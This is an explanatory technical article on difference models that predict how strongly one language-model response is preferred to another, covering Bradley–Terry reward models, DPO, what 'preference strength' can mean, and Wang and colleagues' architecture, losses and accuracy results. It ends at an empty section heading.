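# Predicting how strongly one response is preferred to another: difference models and how they fail

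## How models learn from pairs of responses

A difference model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs a number for how much better the first response is than the second. The number is negative if the second response is better, and its size represents the gap between them. Developers of language models can use it to decide how much each comparison should count in training, so that a clear-cut case counts more than a near tie. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the difference model for this purpose in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, as an addition to a family of methods that train language models on human choices between responses.

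Those methods address a gap in the ordinary training of language models. A language model assigns probabilities to text, and after its first training on a large body of writing it can continue almost any passage, but not always in the useful way developers want. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers then turn to human judgement because nobody can write a formula for what people want from an answer that a computer could optimise. Developers use records of people's preferences in place of that formula.

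### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses and a label for the response that the judge preferred. It is written as a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign calibrated scores, which is the main reason to collect data in this form.

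*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, showed them four to nine responses to the same prompt, and asked them to rank the responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses produces labels for six pairs, and ranking nine produces labels for 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so each label is one person's judgment, which a colleague would have disagreed with in roughly a quarter of cases.

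Some preference pairs involve no human judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 3, a family of open language models, made 125,000 pairs for one training stage by taking every winning response from a 32-billion-parameter model and every losing response from a related 0.6-billion-parameter model. The labels rest on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer.

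### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model scores one response at a time. In the most common design, developers add a small output layer to a language model so that it reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, the score $r(x, y)$. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) classes this design as "discriminative". The training data show only which response in each pair was preferred, without target scores, so developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices.

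The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out in 1928 to rate chess players, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it independently in 1952. In its oldest form every player has a positive strength, and the chance that one player beats another is the first player's strength divided by the sum of the two. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. If the score is the logarithm of the strength, the same rule for two responses $A$ and $B$ becomes

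$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance that a judge prefers $A$. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Inverting the formula shows that the gap between the scores equals the choice log-odds, which is the logarithm of the quotient of the chance that a judge chooses $A$ divided by the chance that the judge chooses $B$. A gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 3 to odds of about 20 to 1. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of −10 and −11. A single score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

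Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted chances fit the labels. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made. The table shows how it behaves. The last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart.

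| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted chance of the judge's choice | Loss | Push on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Training corrects the model strongly when it ranks a pair wrongly, and barely at all when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide gap.

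Labels with only two values can produce a graded score because judges disagree. Suppose that 100 people compare $A$ with $B$ and 73 choose $A$. The average loss over the 100 labels is lowest when the gap is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1, so the frequency of disagreement determines the size of the gap. Most datasets, however, have only one label for each pair. A single label on its own would push the gap up without limit, since the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap the reward model learns therefore depends on what it has learned from other, similar pairs. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that, without an explicit signal of strength, the standard method relies entirely on generalisation from one comparison to another.

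Pukdee and colleagues proved that minimising the loss amounts to finding the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice frequencies. If those frequencies obey the formula and the reward model is flexible enough, training on unlimited data would recover them exactly. If they do not, the trained model is a compromise that may be wrong for any particular pair. Researchers at Anthropic tested the fit in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by comparing the gap between two scores with how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. They found a very close match for a model trained on helpfulness data alone. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that it ranked pairs correctly more often than its gaps implied.

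In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes new responses and the finished reward model scores them. Training then raises the probability of high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point.

### Training directly on the pairs

This procedure is costly, because several large models have to run at once and the language model has to keep writing fresh responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the fresh responses. Their method, DPO, starts from the observation that the penalised problem has an exact solution. In that solution the reward of a response equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability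 that the language model in training gives to the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the penalty holds the two together. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model itself:

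$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over a fixed set of preference pairs. In words, the loss falls when the model raises the probability of the winning response, relative to where it started, by a larger factor than that of the losing response. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the value that Wang and colleagues used in their experiments, a model that has doubled the probability of the winner and halved that of the loser has an implicit reward gap of about 0.28, which corresponds to a 57% chance of preference.

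DPO is called an "offline" method because the set of pairs is complete before training begins. It is still in regular use. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small language model trained with one pass through its preference data, in 140 updates of 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs. The OLMo 3 developers used their 125,000 machine-made pairs in a DPO stage.

### What the label leaves out

Wang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of these pairs with three responses to a question about how to accessorise a strapless dress. Response A suggests statement jewellery, a belt to define the waist, or a clutch bag. Response B suggests a choker necklace, a belt, a clutch bag, earrings and a hair accessory. Response C offers only links to web pages. A and B are of nearly equal quality, and C is useless to someone who wanted an answer. Yet the pair of A and B has the same label as the pair of A and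 C, "A is better".

A dataset with one label per pair loses information about how strong each preference is. If 55 people in 100 preferred A to B and 99 in 100 preferred A to C, the choice log-odds would be 0.2 for the first pair and 4.6 for the second, but the dataset would most likely record only that A was preferred in both cases.

DPO initially gives the two pairs equal weight. Before the first update, the model in training is identical to its frozen copy, so both implicit reward gaps are zero and both pairs have a weight of $\beta/2$ in the gradient. The weights later diverge, but they depend on the model's own implicit rewards, and a pair gets more weight when the model ranks it wrongly. The loss does not account for how much better the judge thought the winner was. *MixDPO* (2026) traces the same assumption to the constant $\beta$, which sets how sharply choices respond to a reward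 gap. Using one value of $\beta$ for the whole dataset treats every label as equally decisive, regardless of who gave it or what the prompt was.

Preference strength is sometimes recorded but not used in training. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two responses at each turn of a conversation and could also mark how strongly they preferred one. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states that they treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. The filter removed some near ties, but the remaining data did not distinguish a mild preference from an overwhelming one.

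The order of preference is enough for a system that only has to pick the best of several known outcomes, but Kaufmann and colleagues give two reasons to learn the strength of preferences too. First, strength matters when actions are risky. Suppose one action usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe, while another is safe but has mediocre results. A slight preference for the good outcome over the mediocre one favors the safe action, while a strong preference might justify the gamble. A record of only which outcome people prefer doesn't distinguish these cases. Second, knowing the strengths lets us infer preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, then B is better than C, provided that a single scale of quality underlies all three judgements.

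### Two ways to predict the missing quantity

Developers who want a strength for each pair, and have no human statement of it, can predict one. The simplest way is to score both responses with a reward model and subtract:

$$d(x, A, B) = r(x, A) - r(x, B).$$

The reward model never sees the two responses together, so it cannot check one against the other. Wang and colleagues considered this a handicap, on the ground that people find it easier to judge two things side by side. Their difference model takes the prompt and both responses as a single input and outputs the number directly:

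$$d(x, A, B) = f(x, A, B).$$

Both methods predict a difference for any pair of responses. A developer can multiply the pair's DPO loss by this difference or use it to require a wider gap between the two responses. For the dress question, the predicted difference would ideally be small between A and B and large between A and C.

It is harder to say whether the number is suited to that use. It might measure how often people would choose A or how much better A seems to one person, and these can differ. Wang and colleagues trained their difference model on Anthropic's comparisons with binary labels, which show only which response was preferred. It is unclear whether a model can learn the strength of a preference from such labels. A response's length, flattery of the user or position in the input could also increase the number without any change in quality. Most preference datasets don't record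 strengths, so it is not obvious what to check the predictions against.

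## What preference strength means

Researchers have used "preference strength" for at least five different quantities. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example that helps separate them. In one pair of responses, the only difference is an obvious spelling error in one of them. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, but correcting the medical advice matters far more than correcting the spelling.

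### Five quantities under one name

Preference strength in the strict sense is the difference in value, or how much better one response is than the other to a particular person. If $v(x,A)$ is the value to that person of response $A$ to prompt $x$, the difference is $v(x,A) - v(x,B)$. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers try to infer it from one of the other four quantities.

The choice log-odds depend only on how often a judge picks $A$, so 99 choices in 100 give about 4.6 for both the spelling pair and the medical pair. If each choice comes from a different person drawn at random, the share of annotators who prefer $A$ is 99%, and it contains the same information as the log-odds. But when one person judges the same pair many times, the log-odds describe how consistently that person picks $A$, not how many people agree.

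One way to measure preference strength is to ask annotators how much better one response is. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs in which four annotators judged each pair and marked the better response as slightly or significantly better. An annotator would probably call the spelling correction slight and the medical correction significant, so the grades distinguish the two pairs. They are coarse, though, because the medical correction would get the same grade as an answer that was merely much clearer than its rival. Whitfill and Slocum add that the steps on a rating scale have no fixed size, so a response rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1.

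Willingness to pay is the largest sum a person would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. It has no top grade and is not limited to fixed steps. The table compares all five quantities, with made-up figures for one typical judge and a panel of 100.

| Quantity | Spelling error removed | Dangerous advice corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in value to one person | Small | Very large |
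| Choice log-odds | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Share of annotators who agree | 99% | 99% |
| Stated grade | Slightly better | Significantly better |
| Willingness to pay | 10 cents | $100 |

A difference model that predicted choice log-odds perfectly would give the same number to the spelling correction and the correction to the medical advice. A developer who weighted training pairs by that number would give the two corrections equal weight.

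### When choices reveal a difference in value

Choice log-odds measure differences in value if people's judgements are equally noisy for every pair. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out what the Bradley–Terry model assumes about annotators' choices. It assumes that every response has a fixed value, and that each annotator perceives that value with a personal error and picks the response that seems better. It also assumes that the difference between the annotator's two errors follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair.

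The width of that curve, its scale $s$, determines how often errors hide a real difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{v(x,A) - v(x,B)}{s}\right).$$

The usual formula contains no $s$ because it sets the noise scale to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes this step explicit when it derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one. Suppose $A$ is better than $B$ by 1 unit of value. With a noise scale of 1, 73% of judges choose $A$ and the log-odds are 1. With a noise scale of 2, 62% choose $A$ and the log-odds are 0.5. Someone who sees only the 62% cannot tell whether the difference in value is 1 with a noise scale of 2, or 0.5 with a noise scale of 1.

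This ambiguity does little harm if the noise scale is the same for every pair. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) notes that multiplying all values and the noise scale by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the unit of value stays unknown. But with a shared noise scale, the log-odds are proportional to the differences in value, so a pair with twice the log-odds has twice the preference strength. A developer who needs only relative weights therefore doesn't need to know the unit.

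If the noise scale varies from pair to pair, the log-odds are no longer proportional to the difference in value. The spelling correction might be worth 1 unit and have a noise scale of 0.2, because anyone can see a misspelt word. The medical correction might be worth 100 units and have a noise scale of 20, because recognising the danger takes medical knowledge. Both pairs would have log-odds of 5, so 99.3% of judges would choose the corrected response in each.

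Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, traces unequal noise to limited attention. In Xing's model, the log-odds for a pair are $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the judge would find after careful thought, $\beta$ reflects how much attention the judge gives to the relevant evidence, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the response shown first. Without a default tendency, $\beta$ is $1/s$. Judges may split evenly because two responses are close in value, which Xing calls "hard because close", or because a large difference is hard to notice, which Xing calls "hard because hidden". A pair in which one answer is fluent but contains a subtle, serious error is of the hidden kind, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would treat it as a near tie.

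Unequal attention can even reverse a ranking. Xing considers three responses, $A$, $B$ and $C$, with values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that judges choose $A$ over $B$ 60% of the time, $A$ over $C$ 60% of the time, and $B$ over $C$ 88% of the time, because the difference between $B$ and $C$ is much easier to notice. The majority chooses the higher-valued response in every pair. Yet if the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put $B$ above $A$, because $B$'s large win over $C$ raises $B$'s score. Xing proved that any values that agree with the majorities can reproduce the same choice frequencies, given suitable levels of attention. Values of 100, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, so collecting more labels would not determine the true values.

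Noise varies between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, each time picking the bar closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known for every choice. The slope relating this difference to the log-odds ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another. With a difference of one step, the first would choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94%. The task tested perception, so the sixfold range may not carry over to people who compare texts, but judges can miss many more things in a text than in a pair of bars.

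*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) retells a counterexample from the statistician Leonard Savage that shows a similar difficulty within a single person. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and a better bicycle to the pony, but he wavers over both choices. He chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If log-odds measured differences in value, and his were 0.2 in each of the two hard choices, the difference between the bicycles would be 0.4, and he would choose the better one only 60% of the time. The noise differs between the choices because two bicycles are easier to compare than a pony and a bicycle.

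Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so they cannot supply choice frequencies. In the experiment with tilted bars, a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target and 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Even 20 labels for a pair would leave a standard error of about ten percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between 73% and 62%. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing language models. With 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, each model was compared more than 26,000 times on average, whereas a response in a reward model's training data is typically compared once.

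Kaufmann and colleagues point out a limit to generalising from other pairs. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with the score of a piece of code.

### Weak preferences and divided populations

Suppose 60% of annotators choose $A$. They may all have the same slight preference for $A$, with random errors leading 40% to choose $B$. Or 60% may firmly prefer $A$ while 40% just as firmly prefer $B$. The share choosing $A$ and the log-odds are the same in both cases, but a small predicted difference would describe every annotator's preference in the first case and no one's in the second.

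Zhang and colleagues looked for disagreement among annotators in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs in which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The strength of these preferences distinguishes such pairs from near ties, which a count of votes could not do.

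The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, annotators compared a 356-word answer with a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Prompts with several reasonable readings contributed to about a fifth of the cases, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Most of the disagreement thus came from differences in taste or interpretation. Such cases do not fit the Bradley–Terry account, in which all annotators perceive one shared value with random error.

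Reward models can predict a strong preference between two responses when annotators are divided over which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined score for each response, then measured the gap between its predictions for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie.

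### Why the order of responses is not enough

Preference strength is the difference in how much one person values two responses, so a divided population has no single preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum avoided this problem by considering only the developer's preferences. They asked whether a training method that uses only data on which response is better can find the model the developer likes best, and proved from four premises that no such method can do so in every case.

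1. The developer has preferences between whole models. The developer can compare any two models, and the preferences never run in a circle. No model is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of getting it outweighs everything else. Mixing two models with a third in the same proportion does not change which one the developer prefers.
2. Preferences between responses follow from preferences between models. Response $A$ is better than $B$ for a prompt if replacing $B$ with $A$ there, and changing nothing else, always improves the model.
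3. The dataset records only the winner of each pair, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.
4. Training has to choose from a limited set of feasible models. A method succeeds only if it finds the developer's favourite for every possible set of preferences and every feasible set.

Suppose that only two models are feasible and that they differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives safe medical advice on the first prompt but makes a spelling error on the second. Model 2 gives dangerous advice on the first but spells correctly on the second. One developer values fixing the medical advice at 100 and fixing the spelling at 1, and so prefers Model 1. Another developer, who is building a proofreading tool, has the reverse values and prefers Model 2. Both prefer safe advice to dangerous advice and correct spelling to errors, so they label every pair the same way and produce identical datasets.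 A training method therefore returns the same model to both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

The proof is sound, but it shows only that failures exist, not how common they are. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training does involve such trade-offs. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them while the average loss fell. The proof also assumes that every label is correct. If labels were equally noisy, choice frequencies would contain information about differences in value. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that possibility separately, using the example of the spelling and medical pairs and the fact that most pairs have a single label.

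Their other theorem identifies data that would be enough. The conditions in the first premise hold exactly when some function $r$ lets the developer rank every model $\pi$ by the total

$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Multiplying $r$ by a positive constant leaves the ranking of models unchanged, and so does adding a constant to the values of all responses to one prompt. Each prompt can therefore have its own zero, but all prompts must share one unit. Bradley–Terry scores meet this requirement only under equal noise, because a noise scale that varied between prompts would give each prompt its own unit.

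Suppose a dataset contains, for every prompt and every pair of responses, the amount of money $w$ that the developer would pay to replace $y$ with $y'$. If $w = r(x,y') - r(x,y)$, the developer can recover $r$, up to the permitted changes, by fitting a reward model whose score gaps match these amounts. The developer most prefers the feasible model with the highest total reward. Whitfill and Slocum call such data "cardinal", meaning that the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order.

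### Whether money can supply the scale

Money measures value accurately only if an extra dollar is always worth the same to a person, however much they have already spent. This is plausible for a few dollars, but someone with little money may value a medical correction highly and still be unable to offer much for it. Sums from different people are also hard to compare, because $5 is a larger sacrifice for a poor person than for a rich one. Whitfill and Slocum put labellers on a common scale by dividing each labeller's sums by the standard deviation of those sums. This removes the effect of wealth, but it would also remove a real difference if one labeller cared more about the answers.

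The labellers stated what they would pay but never had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing a 2005 meta-analysis that, on their reading, found no major difference between stated and real payments. Exaggeration would be harmless if people inflated every sum by the same factor, since the unit is arbitrary, but harmful if it varied by topic. If labellers named generous sums for safety because it sounded right, for example, their answers would overstate how much they value safety.

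The biggest difference between the theorem and practice is the number of people involved. The theorem covers one person's preferences, but five labellers supplied the sums, and their agreement in a small test was only about 67%. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that training on their sums will find the model that the developer, or any one of the labellers, likes best.

It is also unclear whether $r$ measures preference strength at all. A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a preference between models is a preference between gambles. Baccelli and Mongin, who follow an argument from the 1950s, hold that numbers derived from choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose that a developer is indifferent between a guaranteed mediocre answer and an even chance of a good or a useless one. The function $r$ then puts the mediocre answer halfway between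 the other two. The developer may really think it is halfway between them, or may think it is nearly as bad as the useless one but value the certainty of getting it. In either case, $r$ is the right guide for choosing a model. But the amount the developer would pay for a guaranteed improvement might depend on how much better they think the answer is, and that amount need not equal the difference in $r$.

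### Ranking differences instead of responses

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved that a person who can rank the differences between items has in effect fixed a value scale for them, without assigning any numbers. If we know only the order of three responses, their values could be 100, 99 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0. We can tell these cases apart by asking whether the middle response is closer in value to the best or the worst.

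Further questions narrow the values down. If the worst response has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, a response has a value of 0.5 when the step up to it from the worst equals the step from it to the best. Splitting each half the same way gives responses with values of 0.25 and 0.75. These responses serve as markers, and after ten rounds neighboring markers are less than a thousandth apart. Comparing any other response with the markers gives its value to that precision.

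Suppes and Winet made this rigorous with eleven axioms. Several require that the rankings be complete and transitive and that neighbouring differences combine consistently. One requires a midpoint between any two items, which a small collection of responses can satisfy only roughly. Another requires that no difference be infinitely larger than another, so enough small equal steps will always cover a large difference. They proved from these axioms that some function $\varphi$ represents the ranking of differences, and that any other such function has the form $a\varphi + b$, with $a$ positive. The person's rankings therefore determine $\varphi$ except for its zero and unit. Baccelli and Mongin add that this depends on representing strength by subtraction, since $e^{\varphi}$ would represent the same rankings by ratios.

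To show how choices could reveal such a ranking, Suppes and Winet imagined a housewife who receives a toaster and a floor waxer. She may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she trades the toaster, she gains more by going from toaster to waffle iron than she would by going from waxer to blender. This assumes that the appliances do not affect one another's value, for instance that a blender is no more useful to someone who also has a waffle iron.

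The same kind of choice would distinguish the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof. Each could fix either a misspelt answer to one prompt or dangerous medical advice given in response to another, but not both. One would fix the medical advice and the other the spelling. Their choices are still ordinal, but they compare improvements across two prompts, which the theorem's third premise excludes.

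Suppes and Winet also considered payments, but their method needs a weaker assumption than Whitfill and Slocum's. It assumes that people will pay more for a larger difference in value, but not necessarily in proportion to the difference. If someone would pay $1 for the spelling correction and $50 for the medical one, we can infer that the medical correction is worth more to them, but not that it is worth 50 times as much.

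Baccelli and Mongin object to one of the eleven axioms, which makes the difference from $A$ to $B$ equal to the difference from $B$ to $A$. This suits distances, but it would make a person indifferent between an improvement and the corresponding loss. Later versions of the theory use signed differences, so reversing two changes also reverses their ranking. With signed differences, Baccelli and Mongin accept choices between exchanges as evidence of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. They reject choice frequencies and choices between gambles, because the axioms for those don't involve differences in preference. Kaufmann and colleagues apply ranked differences to reward models, using indirect signs of preference strength to rank the comparisons.

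## A model that reads both responses and predicts the difference

The difference model of Wang and colleagues needs only ordinary preference pairs, not ranked differences, payments or grades. It is built much like a reward model, except that the network takes both responses as input together.

### From two responses to one number

Wang and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They joined the prompt and the two responses into one text under the headings "Query", "Response 1" and "Response 2". For example, the text might contain the dress question, then the advice about jewellery, belts and clutch bags, then the list of web links.

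The network splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, for each one. A token's representation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's representation can reflect the prompt and both responses in full. Wang and colleagues replaced the layer that normally turns representations into predictions of the next word with a new linear layer. This layer multiplies each number in the last token's representation by a learned weight and adds up the products. The sum is the predicted difference $f(x, y_1, y_2)$.

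A reward model scores one response at a time, so the responses can be compared only after both scores are final. A difference model reads both responses together, so it can compare them while processing the second. For instance, if both responses recommend a belt, the model's representations of the second response can reflect that overlap. However, the model may not learn to make such comparisons.

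The order of the responses also matters. The representations of Response 1 contain no information about Response 2, while those of Response 2 can draw on Response 1. Swapping the responses therefore changes the calculation, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that the output will only change sign. Subtracting two reward-model scores avoids this problem because $r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ is the negative of $r(x,B) - r(x,A)$.

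### The three losses

The main loss compares the output with the human label. The logistic function turns the output into a probability $p = \sigma(f(x,y_1,y_2))$ that the first response is the better one. With a label $t$ of 1 if the judge preferred the first response and 0 if the judge preferred the second, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L_{\text{label}} = -t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p).$$

Wang and colleagues write the target $t$ for the second case as −1 instead of 0, which cross-entropy does not allow. With $t = 0$, the slope of the loss is $p$, which approaches zero as the prediction approaches the right answer. With $t = -1$, the slope would be $p + 1$, which never falls below 1, so training would push the output down without limit. The −1 is presumably a notation error, since the reported outputs are of ordinary size.

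Two penalties make up for what the architecture does not guarantee:

$$L_{\text{dup}} = f(x,y_1,y_1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{rev}} = \big(f(x,y_1,y_2) + f(x,y_2,y_1)\big)^2.$$

The duplication penalty is zero only if the model predicts a difference of zero when a response is compared with itself. Wang and colleagues apply it to one randomly chosen response from each pair. The reverse penalty is zero only if swapping the responses flips the sign of the predicted difference and leaves its size unchanged, a property called antisymmetry. The total loss is $L_{\text{label}} + \beta_0 L_{\text{dup}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{rev}}$, where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ weight the penalties.

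Suppose the judge preferred response $A$ to response $C$, and a half-trained model gives these outputs:

| First response | Second response | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $C$ | 1.2 |
| $C$ | $A$ | −0.8 |
| $A$ | $A$ | 0.3 |

The model gives the judge's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.2) = 0.77$, so the label loss is $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26. The duplication loss is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and the reverse loss is $(1.2 - 0.8)^2 = 0.16$. With both weights at 0.1, the total is $0.263 + 0.009 + 0.016 = 0.288$. If the judge had preferred $C$, the label loss would have been 1.46 and the other two losses would have been the same.

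Wang and colleagues gave the two penalties the same weight, tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and chose among these values by the training loss. With a weight of 0.01, the penalties in the example would add only 0.0025 to the total. The penalties make the model more likely to follow the two rules but don't guarantee that it will.

### What the size of the output means

The label loss has the same form as the loss of a Bradley–Terry reward model, with $f$ replacing the gap between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Training a difference model is also logistic regression, but the number it fits need not be the difference between two separate scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the target explicit by defining the score of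 a pair as the log-odds that one response is chosen over the other, with the Bradley–Terry formula as a special case.

The labels don't record how strongly one response is preferred, so the size of the model's output, like a reward model's score gap, is an estimate of the log-odds that a judge would choose one response over the other, generalised from similar pairs. The output should be small for the kinds of pairs on which judges tend to disagree.

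Wang and colleagues offer another reason why doubtful pairs should get small outputs. They trained the difference model for only one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, and networks tend to learn easy examples before hard ones. The model's outputs for hard pairs should therefore still be small. By the same reasoning, further passes could let the model memorise the labels of near ties and give those pairs large outputs too. This matters because Wang and colleagues trained the difference model on the same pairs that they later weighted in DPO.

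If the outputs were exact log-odds, they would also predict how often the model agrees with the human labels. For example, the model should agree with the label on 73% of the pairs where its output is 1 or −1. Wang and colleagues report the model's accuracy for four ranges of output, which allows a rough check.

| Size of the output | Accuracy expected from exact log-odds | Accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|
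| 0 to 1 | 50–73% | 62.6% |
| 1 to 2 | 73–88% | 71.7% |
| 2 to 3 | 88–95% | 85.3% |
| 3 or more | 95% or more | 97.7% |

Accuracy rises steadily with the size of the output, so the size carries information about how predictable a judge's choice is. In the two middle ranges, the outputs are somewhat too large, because accuracies of 71.7% and 85.3% correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 1.8, each just below its range. The check measures only how often judges choose a response, so the result would be the same even if every judge had cared very little about the choice.

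### Accuracy on held-out dialogues

For the main test, Wang and colleagues trained a difference model and a reward model from the same starting model, with the same settings, on 76,300 of Anthropic's dialogues. On 5,100 further dialogues, they then counted how often each model picked the response the human judge had preferred.

| Model | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference model | 1 | 71.5% |
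| Difference model without the two penalties | 1 | 70.8% |
| Reward model | 1 | 67.5% |
| Reward model | 3 | 69.8% |

With 5,100 test dialogues, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The difference model's 4-point lead over the equally trained reward model is far too large to be explained by the choice of test dialogues. Its 1.7-point lead over the reward model trained for three epochs is less certain, at about twice the standard error of a difference between two independent figures. Both models were tested on the same dialogues, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that. The 0.7-point gain from the penalties, about 36 dialogues, could easily be chance. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and a second run with the data in a different order could score slightly higher or lower.

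The reward model was evidently still improving after its first epoch, so the difference model may have learned faster without being better in the long run. The comparison cannot show whether this is so because it does not include a difference model trained for three epochs.

Accuracy measures only whether the model prefers the right response, not by how much. Multiplying every output by ten, or replacing every positive output with 1 and every negative one with −1, would leave all four figures unchanged. This is enough if the model only has to pick the better response, and Sun and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier can do that as well as a Bradley–Terry model. But a developer who multiplies training losses by the predicted difference also depends on its size, which the 71.5% accuracy doesn't measure.

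### Earlier models that read both responses

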